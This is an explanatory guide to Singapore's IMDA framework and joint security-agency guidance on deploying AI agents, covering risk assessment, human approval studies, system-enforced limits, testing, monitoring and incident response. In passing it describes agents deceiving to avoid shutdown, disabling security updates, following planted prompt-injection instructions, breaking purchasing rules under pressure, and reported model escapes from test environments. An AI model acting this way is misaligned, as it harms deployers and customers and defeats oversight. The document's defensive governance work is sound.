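| Outside provider | No, apart from the model | Yes, with limited visibility |
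| System complexity | One agent with several tools | One agent with one job |

The refund agent looks riskier on most rows. IMDA uses financial transactions as an example of high impact, and an agent that summarises internal meetings as an example of low impact. But counting rows gives every factor equal weight, which IMDA never suggests doing.

A careful assessor might estimate the average loss instead. If the refund agent handles 1,000 requests a month and wrongly pays 2% of them, at $40 each, the shop loses $800 a month. If a leak of the transcripts would cost $200,000 and has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening in any month, the average loss from a leak is $200 a month, so the refund agent is still the greater risk.

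A second assessor might care more about the worst case. If the payment system caps total refunds at $5,000 a day, a leak could still cost $200,000, so this assessor would rank the summariser first.

The two could disagree even if both used the average. If the chance of a leak were estimated at one in 200 instead of one in 1,000, the summariser's expected loss would be $1,000 a month, above the refund agent's $800. The shop probably has no data to show which estimate is right, especially for a supplier's product it can't inspect.

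### Who should decide how much risk is acceptable

IMDA leaves these choices to the organisation. It notes that some risk will always remain after all the safeguards, and that each organisation should decide whether it can tolerate this residual risk.

There is a good case for letting each organisation set its own risk threshold. A loss of $5,000 might close a small shop and go unnoticed at a supermarket chain. A single threshold for a shop and a bank would either create too much paperwork for the shop or be too loose to be useful to the bank. The organisation also knows things an outsider doesn't, such as whether its staff could process refunds by hand for a week if the agent failed.

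Organisations in IMDA's case studies use this freedom in different ways. Dayos, a Singapore company that sells office automation, sorted its own IT requests by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles the lowest tier, about 60% of requests, without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency, with stricter review for the higher levels.

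Dayos left likelihood out of its three questions and added one about human review, which isn't among IMDA's factors. It puts password resets in the lowest tier because it considers them fully reversible. A security specialist might rank them higher, since an attacker who obtains a reset could read private messages before anyone reverses it.

The main weakness of letting organisations decide how much risk is tolerable is that they don't bear all of the harm. If the summariser leaks a discussion of an employee's illness, the shop may lose money, but the employee loses their privacy and had no say in the decision.

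Singapore may narrow this discretion for the most serious uses. Josephine Teo, the minister who launched the framework, said in October the government was studying stronger safeguards for them, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). A day later, CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reported that the government was also reviewing its frameworks to account for more autonomous agents.

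### The joint guidance on careful adoption

In their joint guidance, CISA (2026) and five other agencies, including NCSC-NZ, say organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also advise starting small, assuming that agents may behave unexpectedly, and putting containment and reversibility ahead of efficiency.

The agencies sort risks by cause, where IMDA sorts harms by outcome. Their five groups are:

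- *Privilege*: an agent has more access than it needs. One example is a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings instead of only those of the person asking.
- *Design and configuration*: the organisation sets the system up insecurely, perhaps by failing to separate one agent's environment from another's.
- *Behaviour*: the agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. Told to maximise a system's uptime, it might disable security updates to avoid restarts.
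- *Structural*: connections between agents and tools let a small fault spread.
- *Accountability*: so many agents and steps contribute to an action that nobody can tell what caused it.

The behaviour group includes deception, such as an agent misrepresenting its actions to avoid a shutdown, which IMDA does not list separately among its five harms. IMDA does list unfair treatment, which the security agencies mention only in passing. A company that relied only on the agencies' guidance could easily overlook the customers whose clumsily worded complaints the refund agent rejects.

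One of the agencies' scenarios resembles the shop's situation. A company uses an agent to sort customer support tickets and look up accounts. It connects a scheduling component from another supplier without properly reviewing what that component can access. An attacker compromises the component, and the agent keeps using permissions that the system checked only at start-up. Because the company has not separated its agents properly, the attacker then reaches the ones that handle billing and refunds. Taint tracing across the whole system might have found this route, which a review of the refund agent alone would probably have missed.

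The agencies' method for individual actions is closer to Singapore's. They tell organisations to classify each action by impact, likelihood and reversibility and to choose safeguards accordingly, but again give no weights or thresholds. A single agent can therefore have both low-risk actions, such as looking up an order, and high-risk ones, such as paying a large refund.

The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but they also recommend that high-stakes actions require agreement among several agents as well as a person's approval. Organisations that strictly followed the first recommendation would have little need for the second. The agencies may expect many readers to use agents for riskier tasks than they advise.

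Read literally, the joint guidance would rule out Bank of Singapore's memo-writing agents, because they use clients' tax filings, which are sensitive. Yet IMDA presents the same system as an example of how to limit risk. The guidance might also rule out the refund agent, which handles customers' addresses and makes payments, and the meeting summariser, unless the shop kept it out of meetings about pay and dismissals.

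## Human accountability, approval and user responsibility

Accountability, oversight and approval are easy to confuse. Accountability means that someone answers for the outcome. Oversight means that someone can see what the agent is doing and intervene. Approval means that the agent can't continue until someone agrees.

In the shop, a manager has to approve any refund above $100. A supervisor who watches a live list of refunds and can pause the agent has oversight without having to approve any of them. The shop is accountable for every refund, including those nobody looked at. Approval can also involve very little oversight. If the manager's screen shows only "Refund $140 to customer 2281?", the manager can reject the refund but can't tell whether it is justified.

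*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that nobody can approve every action of an agent that plans and acts over a long task. It recommends combining approval, monitoring and reviews of overall results, depending on the stakes. IMDA also accepts that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale.

### Duties inside the organisation

IMDA divides responsibility among four groups, as an illustration that organisations can adapt.

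| Group | Main duties | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Set goals, permitted uses, limits on data access and escalation procedures | The owner decides that the agent may handle refunds but not staff records |
| Product teams | Design, build, test and monitor the agent, and teach people to use it | A programmer builds the $100 checkpoint |
| Cybersecurity teams | Set baseline safeguards, model threats and attack the system to find weaknesses | A contractor sends the agent doctored photos |
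| Users | Use the agent responsibly, attend training, follow policy and report faults | A clerk reports a strange refund |

In a small business, one person may fill the first three rows, so nobody independent checks that person's decisions.

The professional services firm PwC has enough staff to separate the roles. Its Singapore office uses three agents to draft research sections for internal reports. A "use case owner" is accountable for whether the application is appropriate and whether human oversight is in place. A technology risk team advises on controls, the firm's AI Factory builds and maintains the system, and subject specialists check each draft before anyone relies on it. The use case owner would also be accountable if the specialists routinely approved drafts without reading them.

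### Duties among suppliers

IMDA names the kinds of company in the supply chain but doesn't give each one a list of duties. Most of its advice is for the deployer, which it says should use contracts to settle who is responsible for security, performance and data protection.

Suppose the payment tool reports a failure when a payment has gone through, and the agent pays again. The tool provider sent a false report, the system provider that built the agent let it retry without checking whether the first payment had gone through, and the shop set no limit on repeat payments. The contracts may determine which company bears the loss, but the shop still has to sort out its accounts and its customers' complaints.

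IMDA also advises deployers to ask suppliers what their agents can do and how they handle data. It recommends looking for features such as a separate identity token for each agent and a log of its tool calls. If a product lacks them, the deployer can choose another, build its own or narrow the task, for example by keeping sensitive data away from the agent.

A bank can negotiate over these points, but a small shop usually has to accept the supplier's standard terms. The most useful part of the advice for the shop is therefore narrowing the task, which it can do without the supplier's agreement.

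### When an agent should stop and ask

IMDA suggests checkpoints for four kinds of action:

- *High-stakes*: editing sensitive data, making a final decision in a field such as health care or law, or doing something that may create legal liability.
- *Irreversible*: permanently deleting data, sending a message or making a payment.
- *Atypical*: doing something unusual for that agent, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
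- *User-defined*: crossing a limit that the user has set, such as a maximum price for purchases.

Payments and messages are both on the list of irreversible actions, but IMDA writes only that checkpoints "can include" these actions, so the shop doesn't have to require approval for every refund and confirmation email. One of IMDA's levels of human involvement requires approval only for payments above a set amount, which the shop has to choose itself. If the threshold is $100, a fraudster could submit forty claims for $99 without triggering approval, so the shop also needs a daily cap or automated monitoring that detects the pattern.

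The approval request should be short and clear, without long logs or raw data. Version 1.5 added that it should make the risk plain and include useful details such as a confidence score. For the shop, a good request might read: "Refund $140 for a cracked kettle. The photo matches the product. This is the customer's second claim this year. We cannot reverse the payment."

A yes or no from the reviewer is enough for a simple action. For a complicated one, IMDA suggests letting the reviewer edit the agent's plan before work starts. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written reason for approving or rejecting it.

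*Waypoint* (2026) cites research in which reviewing a plausible plan increased misplaced trust. It also discusses HULA, a system in which software engineers approve a coding plan before the agent carries it out. Engineers approved 82% of the plans HULA successfully generated, but that figure doesn't measure how carefully they read the plans.

CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, varies how long an approval lasts. It can read files without asking. Permission to edit files expires at the end of the session, while permission to run a particular command can be permanent for a project. CodeBuddy explains complex commands in plain language and can ask again if a new command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious. Permanent permission saves the user from repeated prompts, but the user may have granted it after seeing one harmless example.

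When nobody is available to answer an approval request, Version 1.5 recommends denying the action by default. For example, a $140 refund requested at midnight would wait until morning.

### Automation bias and its remedies

Automation bias is the tendency to over-trust an automated system, especially one that has worked well before. A manager who has approved 500 sound refunds proposed by an AI agent has some reason to expect the next one to be sound, and may therefore stop checking closely.

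The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Similarly, many approval screens make refusing more work than approving, because approving takes one click and refusing requires a written explanation. IMDA suggests requiring a written reason for both answers, which would remove that difference.

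In version 1.0, IMDA advised organisations to train reviewers and audit their work, without explaining how to audit it. Version 1.5 added two measures, the override rate (how often reviewers reject or change what the agent proposes) and reviewers' response time. A low override rate may mean that reviewers approve everything, and a short response time may mean that they are tired or trust the agent too much. IMDA also suggests looking for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from other reviewers' decisions.

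The override rate is hard to interpret because a low rate could mean that the reviewer is careless or that the agent is good. Suppose 1% of the refund agent's requests are bad. A perfect reviewer would reject only those, and a careless one might reject none. At 100 requests a day, more than a third of days would have no bad requests, so the two reviewers' daily records would often be identical.

Frequent approval does not necessarily show trust. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review under time pressure. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, showing that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. An audit that counted only rejected requests would miss those interruptions.

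The shop could test its reviewers more directly by adding a few fake bad requests to the queue and counting how many they catch. It would have to make sure that an approved fake couldn't trigger a real payment.

Version 1.5 also warns that reviewers need enough knowledge of the subject to judge the agent's work. Reading the agent's written reasoning is not a substitute, because it may not accurately describe how the agent reached its answer.

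### How much time approval takes

Suppose the shop has grown into a chain whose agents take 2,000 actions a day, and each approval takes two minutes. If the chain sends 5% of actions for approval, staff spend about 3 hours and 20 minutes a day reviewing 100 requests. If it sends 50%, they need about 33 hours to review 1,000 requests, which would occupy more than four people for an eight-hour day.

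If the chain sent 30% for approval, as Dayos does with its IT requests, it would need 20 hours a day.

Small differences between agents can also affect how much human review they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability target, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Across the chain's 2,000 actions, that gap would add up to more than six hours of review a day.

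If the chain gave all 1,000 requests to one person, that person would have 29 seconds for each. Many users respond to such pressure by turning the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed the agent to act without asking, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to help. These reports can't show how often automatic approval ends badly, because they leave out sessions in which nothing went wrong. But they suggest that asking too often can leave an organisation with no working checkpoint.

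### Whether reviewers catch errors

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests what reviewers need to see. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know what is in the file.

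Eighty volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe. The researchers divided them equally among four screens.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
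| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The benefit of rearranging it is uncertain, because the estimated difference between the last two screens ranged from 20 points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. Reviewers with a log did much better than those with a short description, which counts against IMDA's advice to avoid long logs. A short request helps only if it includes the fact that makes the action dangerous.

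These approval rates are worryingly high given that half of the requests were unsafe. In a real shop, perhaps one in a hundred would be unsafe, and reviewers might well be less alert. But the volunteers had no money or customers of their own at stake, which may have made them less careful.

Letting users set their own checkpoints doesn't reliably help either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails and travel. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of these overreaching actions.

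Another group first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. In this group, about 60% of the unrequested actions went through. The participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then said yes when the agent asked. Yan counted any action the task didn't require as overreach, but some users may have welcomed the extra help. Nearly everyone, for example, let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But 35% of the participants who were asked to approve each action let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet.

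Reviewing finished work is also difficult. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people who knew Python a series of tasks to do with a coding agent. In some tasks the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks didn't detect, and the researchers had warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at four or five out of five.

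Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. This gives some support to tracking response times, though part of the gap is probably time spent fixing the code. A visible failure made participants more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between.

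A better display can make reviewers more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), 12 employees of a large technology company judged answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. They judged 73% correctly with the ordinary display and 77% with a new one that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which is not a meaningful difference in such a small study. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old. Each check took nearly four minutes, so checking the chain's 1,000 requests would take more than 60 hours.

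*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises much oversight research for relying on controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks, and these experiments have that limitation. A shop manager's knowledge of the products and customers should make reviews more reliable, although having to do them every day probably makes them less so. The exact percentages won't carry over to the shop, but a deployer should expect its reviewers to approve some bad actions. It therefore has good reason to put a hard cap on refunds even if a manager approves the large ones.

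### What users should know

IMDA separates users who interact with an agent, such as the shop's customers, from employees who use one in their own work.

Customers mainly need information. The organisation should tell them at the point of contact, not in a separate document, that they are dealing with an agent. It should explain what the agent can do and decide, how it uses their data and what they are responsible for checking. It should also give them a human contact for when the agent malfunctions or they disagree with its decision. The contact is probably the most valuable of these to a customer whose refund the agent has wrongly refused, because knowing that an agent made the decision doesn't reverse it.

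Employees need the same information plus training. They should learn which tasks and data not to give the agent, how to instruct it and how it commonly fails, such as by getting stuck in a loop after an error. IMDA also recommends refresher courses and a way to report mistakes. X0PA, which sells recruitment software, trains recruiters to notice when its agents may have misread an unusual career path. Recruiters and hiring managers decide who is shortlisted and make the final selection.

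Workday's agents explain the data and factors behind their sensitive recommendations. A recruiter can check these explanations, but one that looks sensible can still be misleading. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' experiments, people who accepted wrong answers often cited the agent's "reasonable" process.

### Keeping the skills that agents take over

Agents often take over the entry-level tasks that teach new staff a job. IMDA warns that people may lose basic knowledge of the work, or "tradecraft". Version 1.5 gives more attention to what happens when an agent fails and nobody remembers how to do the job by hand. IMDA advises organisations to identify the core abilities each job requires and provide enough training and practice to keep them. The shop might have every clerk settle a batch of refund claims each month without the agent.

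Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve people, one of whom described their own coding skills as "getting rusty" because AI generated everything. In the experiment, beginners caught 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures are uncertain. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

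If that pattern holds elsewhere, approval also weakens when people lose skills. For example, a clerk who has never judged a refund claim for a damaged kettle may later become the manager who approves large refunds.

### Whether responsibility falls on the wrong people

One objection to the title of the framework's fourth part, "Enable end-user responsibility", is that making users responsible could shift the burden away from the organisation, even though users have little control over an agent that someone else chose, built and configured. IMDA suggests, for example, that an organisation might ask users to double-check all the information an agent gives them. The shop's customers can't see the order database or the agent's instructions. They also can't supervise the agent while it is running, which *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues is necessary because people can't reliably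 catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

The reply is that IMDA keeps the deploying organisation accountable throughout. Most of its advice under this heading covers what the organisation should provide, including training, disclosure and a person to contact. IMDA also wants users to have enough information to hold the organisation accountable. This reply is fairly convincing for customers, because a notice asking them to check the agent's work doesn't cancel the shop's own responsibility.

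IMDA writes that accountability "also extends" to end users, but this is less convincing when those users are employees. IMDA doesn't explain how to divide the blame between a clerk who approves a fraudulent refund and an employer who gave the clerk 29 seconds to decide. The employer could use the clerk's response times, which IMDA recommends tracking as a sign of fatigue, as evidence against the clerk.

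PwC's arrangement handles this better because it makes a named owner accountable for whether the oversight works. In the shop, that owner would be whoever decided how many refunds each clerk had to review.

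## Technical controls, testing, monitoring and incident response

Reviewers will approve some bad actions, so an agent also needs limits that don't depend on a reviewer's attention. IMDA's technical advice covers design, testing, gradual release and monitoring. Early on, developers have to decide which limits to put in the model's instructions and which to build into the software around it.

### Limits that the system enforces

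A $100 refund limit written into an agent's instructions is a prompt-layer safeguard, which works only if the model follows it. The same limit built into the payment system is a rule-based safeguard.

Version 1.5 recommends rule-based safeguards over prompt-layer ones, especially for higher-risk actions. A developer can block a tool or make it read-only instead of instructing the agent not to use it. If the agent has to follow a set procedure, the developer can build the order of steps into the software. For example, the shop's payment system could block payment until the database has confirmed the order.

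IMDA also notes that different users tend to define prompt-layer safeguards differently, while an organisation can define a system rule once for everyone. Human approval can likewise be required through a prompt or a system rule. If the refund agent is only instructed to ask a manager, nothing enforces approval when the model overlooks that instruction. IMDA therefore recommends in its OpenClaw case study that approval be enforced through the system where possible.

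Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, takes this approach with its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Salaries and bank details stay inside that hardware. The agent sees only reference codes for employees, so a prompt injection can't extract bank account numbers from it. The cap on the total would not by itself catch an error that overpaid one employee and underpaid another.

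Rule-based safeguards share this weakness. They work only on problems that someone has anticipated and defined exactly. A cap on refunds, for example, cannot determine whether a photo shows a cracked kettle.

### Safeguards that use a model

IMDA accepts model-based safeguards, which use a model to check for risks that fixed rules can't easily define, and gives harmful content as an example. A list of banned words would miss a politely worded threat and might block a customer who complains that a kettle "nearly killed" them. A model can usually distinguish the two, but it can also make mistakes, and a message that misleads the agent might also mislead the model checking it.

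Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, uses both kinds of safeguard in an agent that fills in security questionnaires. A language model criticises each draft answer, judging whether the evidence supports it, and automatic scores measure the draft's relevance and faithfulness to the sources. If the draft doesn't pass both checks within three attempts, the system stops. The agent also tended to rely on expired documents. The team fixed this with a rule that software can apply exactly, by labelling documents with their versions and expiry dates so that the system used only current ones.

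Some safeguards, which IMDA calls runtime controls, act while the agent is working. A rate limit might stop the refund agent after twenty payments in an hour, even if each payment looks acceptable.

IMDA gives sample controls for several parts of an agentic system:

- *Planning*: the agent restates the request and asks for clarification before it starts.
- *Tools*: each tool accepts only strictly formatted input, so the payment tool might require a valid order number and an amount.
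- *Protocols*: the agent can connect only to servers on an approved list.
- *Several agents*: agents exchange structured messages instead of free text, which makes it harder for stray instructions to spread.

The planning control is itself only an instruction to the model, so IMDA's preference for rules isn't a ban on prompts.

IMDA refers readers to GovTech's Agentic Risk and Capability Framework and the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's draft for a more comprehensive list of controls. It also recommends GovTech's framework for further reading on the risks. The shop's owner could use IMDA's short table to see what kinds of control exist, but the programmer would need the longer list to choose among them. A shop with a single agent could skip the controls on messages between agents.

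### How well agents follow written rules

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, August 2026) tested how far a company can rely on instructions alone. The researchers set up twelve language models as purchasing assistants in a simulated company and told each one to watch costs and delivery times. An employee then asked for toner cartridges, which the assistant could buy from any of five vendors. Three charged between $2,800 and $3,100 but lacked an environmental certificate. The two certified vendors charged $5,200 and $5,800, delivered later and had slightly lower quality.

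The model's instructions mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. The researchers worded it as a command to use certified vendors, a neutral statement that the regulation existed, or a rule that was explicitly not mandatory. They also varied the fine. In the "small fine" version, an audit was unlikely and the penalty was $2,400, exactly the price difference between the cheapest vendor and the cheapest certified one. A company that cared only about money would break the rule, because the fine would at most cancel the saving.

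Overall, the models chose a certified vendor between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. The table gives the percentage of certified purchases for six of these models under four conditions.

| Model | Command, no fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Command, small fine | Not mandatory, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 81 | 100 | 100 |
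| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 60 | 100 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 40 | 34 | 18 |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83 | 19 | 62 | 27 |

Ten of the twelve models obeyed a plain command every time. With the small fine added, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34%, though five models stayed at 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop to a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price.

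Pressure from people also weakened compliance. The assistant could abandon the rule when a manager on a tight budget asked it to save money. Stronger company policies in the instructions reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. Neither standard benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of how they trained their models predicted which models would comply.

Okamoto and colleagues counted any uncertified purchase as non-compliance, even when the instructions said certification wasn't mandatory, so some of these "failures" were arguably permitted. They also tested mostly open-weight models, which companies can download and adapt, and other models may behave differently. But the finding that one extra sentence can undo a rule supports IMDA's preference for system-level limits. A purchasing system that rejected uncertified vendors for orders over $1,000 would have blocked these purchases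 whichever model made them, though the company would also have to stop agents from splitting large orders into smaller ones.

### What to test before release

IMDA suggests testing agents for four things beyond the usual software checks:

| What to test | Question | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Task completion | Does the agent finish the task accurately? | The right customer receives $40 |
| Policy compliance | Does it follow procedures and seek approval when required? | A $140 request goes to the manager |
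| Tool use | Does it call the right tools, with the right permissions and inputs, in the right order? | It opens the order before it pays |
| Robustness | Does it cope with errors and unusual cases? | The payment system times out, and the agent checks before it tries again |

An agent can produce the right result through a faulty process. A refund agent that pays $40 without opening the order would pass a test of the result alone if the item happened to cost $40. IMDA therefore advises testing the whole workflow, including the agent's reasoning and its use of tools. Agents that work together also need testing as a group, for example to see what happens to the others after an attacker compromises one.

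The test environment should be as close to the real one as is safe. The shop could connect the agent to a copy of its order database and a payment system that moves no money.

Google and three Singaporean government bodies followed this approach in trials of computer-use agents. One agent, which helped people apply for social assistance, often included personal details that the testers had given it but the application didn't need. Its logged reasoning showed that it sometimes considered the details relevant and sometimes assumed that it had to use everything it received. These mistakes need different corrections, and the testers couldn't have identified which one the agent had made from the completed form alone. In another trial, a chatbot's replies contained planted instructions, and the agent sometimes followed them to arbitrary web addresses. An approved list of websites would block most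 such visits, regardless of why the agent attempted them.

City Developments Limited, a Singaporean property company, was mainly worried about information leaking between departments. Testers from the consultancy Knovel Engineering used seven accounts with different access rights across four areas of the business. They logged in as a user with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about other areas, such as a hotel's revenue, then compared the answers with those given to authorised users. They also showed the system partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would fill in the rest. The system might have refused a direct question, which would have made the test results misleadingly good.

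### Why one successful run is not enough

An agent may handle a request correctly once and get it wrong the next time, because language models choose their output partly at random. IMDA recommends repeating tests, making small changes to the inputs and using varied data. It doesn't specify how many times to repeat a test, but simple probability can help testers choose a number.

Suppose an agent needs 20 steps to finish a task and gets each step right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and every one has to succeed, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 95% per step, the agent would finish about 36% of tasks correctly. To finish 99% of them correctly, it would need to get each step right about 99.95% of the time.

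In practice, steps aren't fully independent. An agent that misreads the order number in step two may get everything after it wrong, which concentrates several errors in one failed task instead of spreading them across many. Agents can also correct their own mistakes. If this one corrected half of its errors, each step would effectively be 99.5% reliable and the agent would finish about 90% of tasks. Developers therefore have to measure success on whole tasks rather than calculate it from the steps.

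Rare faults are harder to find. Suppose that once in every 1,000 runs, on average, the refund agent pays the wrong customer. The probability that *n* independent runs all avoid the fault is 0.999ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once, this has to fall to 5%:

0.999ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994

The shop would need about 3,000 test runs to be reasonably sure of seeing the fault. With 100 runs, it would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it, and with 1,000, it would still have more than a one-in-three chance of missing it. Yet an agent with this fault that handled 1,000 requests a month would pay the wrong customer about once a month.

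If 3,000 runs produce no wrong payments, the shop can be roughly 95% confident that the true rate is below one in 1,000, but it can't conclude that the rate is zero.

This holds only if the test requests resemble real ones. Running the same kettle complaint 3,000 times would reveal little about a fault that occurs only when a customer writes in Tamil. Attackers are a further problem because they don't choose requests at random. Someone who finds a photo that reliably triggers a wrong payment can send it every day, however rarely such photos appear among ordinary complaints. The shop therefore needs to test with deliberate attacks as well as a large sample of requests.

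Testers also need a way to judge thousands of results. IMDA suggests using exact software checks for structured tool calls, such as whether the payment matched the order, and using models or people to assess the agent's less structured reasoning. Reviewing 3,000 runs by hand at two minutes each would take 100 hours.

### Releasing an agent gradually

A gradual rollout limits the harm an undiscovered fault can do. IMDA suggests limiting who can use the agent at first, which tools it can use or which systems it can reach. The shop might let two experienced clerks use the refund agent for kettles only, then extend it to other products.

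GovTech introduced coding assistants in phases. Its own staff got Windsurf and GitHub Copilot in October 2025, and Claude Code in April 2026. In the first phase, the assistants could work only on lower-risk systems and couldn't connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and tested a controlled way to reach approved tool servers. The second phase extends the assistants to other government agencies and then to contractors.

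In the first phase, GovTech found security risks, and it also found that constant approval requests were a burden. It therefore let developers use sandboxes in which agents could run some commands without human approval when the possible damage was small.

A small trial can still miss rare faults. If the two clerks process 100 refunds, they probably won't see a fault that occurs once in 1,000. They are more likely to notice common problems that the developers didn't think to test, such as customers attaching a video instead of a photo.

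### Monitoring an agent at work

IMDA expects organisations to log what their agents do after release, concentrating on high-risk activities such as payments and database changes. The logs let staff stop an agent during a failure, find the cause afterwards and audit the system regularly. Agents shouldn't be able to delete the records of their own failures.

Someone also has to decide what should trigger an alert. A fixed threshold might alert staff if the refund agent tries to open payroll records or calls the payment tool ten times in a minute. Statistical methods can flag unusual patterns, such as a sudden rise in refunds to one postcode. IMDA also suggests using agents to monitor other agents.

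Alarms can overwhelm the people who answer them. Suppose the chain's agents take 2,000 actions a day and two are seriously wrong. A monitor that catches both but also flags 1% of the harmless actions would raise about 22 alarms a day, 20 of them false. Staff who see ten false alarms for each real one may stop looking carefully. A less sensitive monitor would raise fewer false alarms but might miss one of the two bad actions.

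IMDA recommends matching the response to the risk. Staff can review a minor alert at a scheduled time, while a serious one might pause the agent until someone reviews the alert. For a catastrophic failure, IMDA advises being ready to terminate the agent and switch to a fallback, which for the shop could mean processing refunds by hand.

Okamoto and colleagues' results suggest that a monitor could usefully search for cases where a model cites a rule in its stated reasoning and then breaks it. Across more than 6,000 violations, the models mentioned the rule 96% of the time, typically while explaining why they weren't following it. Such a monitor would miss silent violations, where the model doesn't mention the rule. These ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% depending on the model. Two of the models with the most silent violations were also among the four most compliant, so a deployer can't assume that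 a compliant model is easy to audit.

### Reviewing changes

Version 1.5 adds advice on managing changes, because a small modification can have large effects in a complicated system. IMDA recommends deciding in advance what should trigger a review, such as a new model or tool, a change in the business, worse performance or a new legal requirement. For instance, if the shop starts selling furniture, its refund agent will face larger claims and different photos even though its software hasn't changed.

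IMDA suggests matching the depth of review to the risk. Minor changes, such as refining a prompt, would go through a lighter process, while a new model or greater autonomy would require a full governance review. Changes that affect high-stakes decisions may call for an immediate new risk assessment.

Prompt changes may deserve more caution than this. In Okamoto and colleagues' experiment, a short addition about audits and fines took one model from always following the rule to breaking it about two-thirds of the time. A well-meaning lawyer could easily have added those words to make the instructions more accurate. The shop could keep the paperwork light for prompt edits and still rerun its automated tests after each one.

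Okamoto and colleagues also criticise earlier frameworks, including NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, for assuming that an agent's constraints stay fixed after deployment. Version 1.5 largely avoids this mistake by recommending runtime controls and continued testing. But change review would not catch a manager who types "just get the cheapest one" into a chat, because this isn't a formal change. Only a limit in the purchasing system or a monitor could catch it.

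### The October 2026 practices for control incidents

In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA issued ten practices that cover what to do when an agent escapes its limits. That summer, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all reported that their models had left test environments and broken into real organisations (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). In one of these incidents, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July.

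The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) describes a narrower focus on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. But in a press release, the NSA (2026) urged all organisations using such systems to adopt the practices. The shop could reasonably adopt a few of them, such as practising how to shut down its agent, without building a laboratory's test facilities.

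| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls<br>2. Prepare staff and the organisation |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity<br>4. Check and secure the monitors |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence<br>6. Limit and shut down unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties<br>9. Notify government<br>10. Share information publicly |

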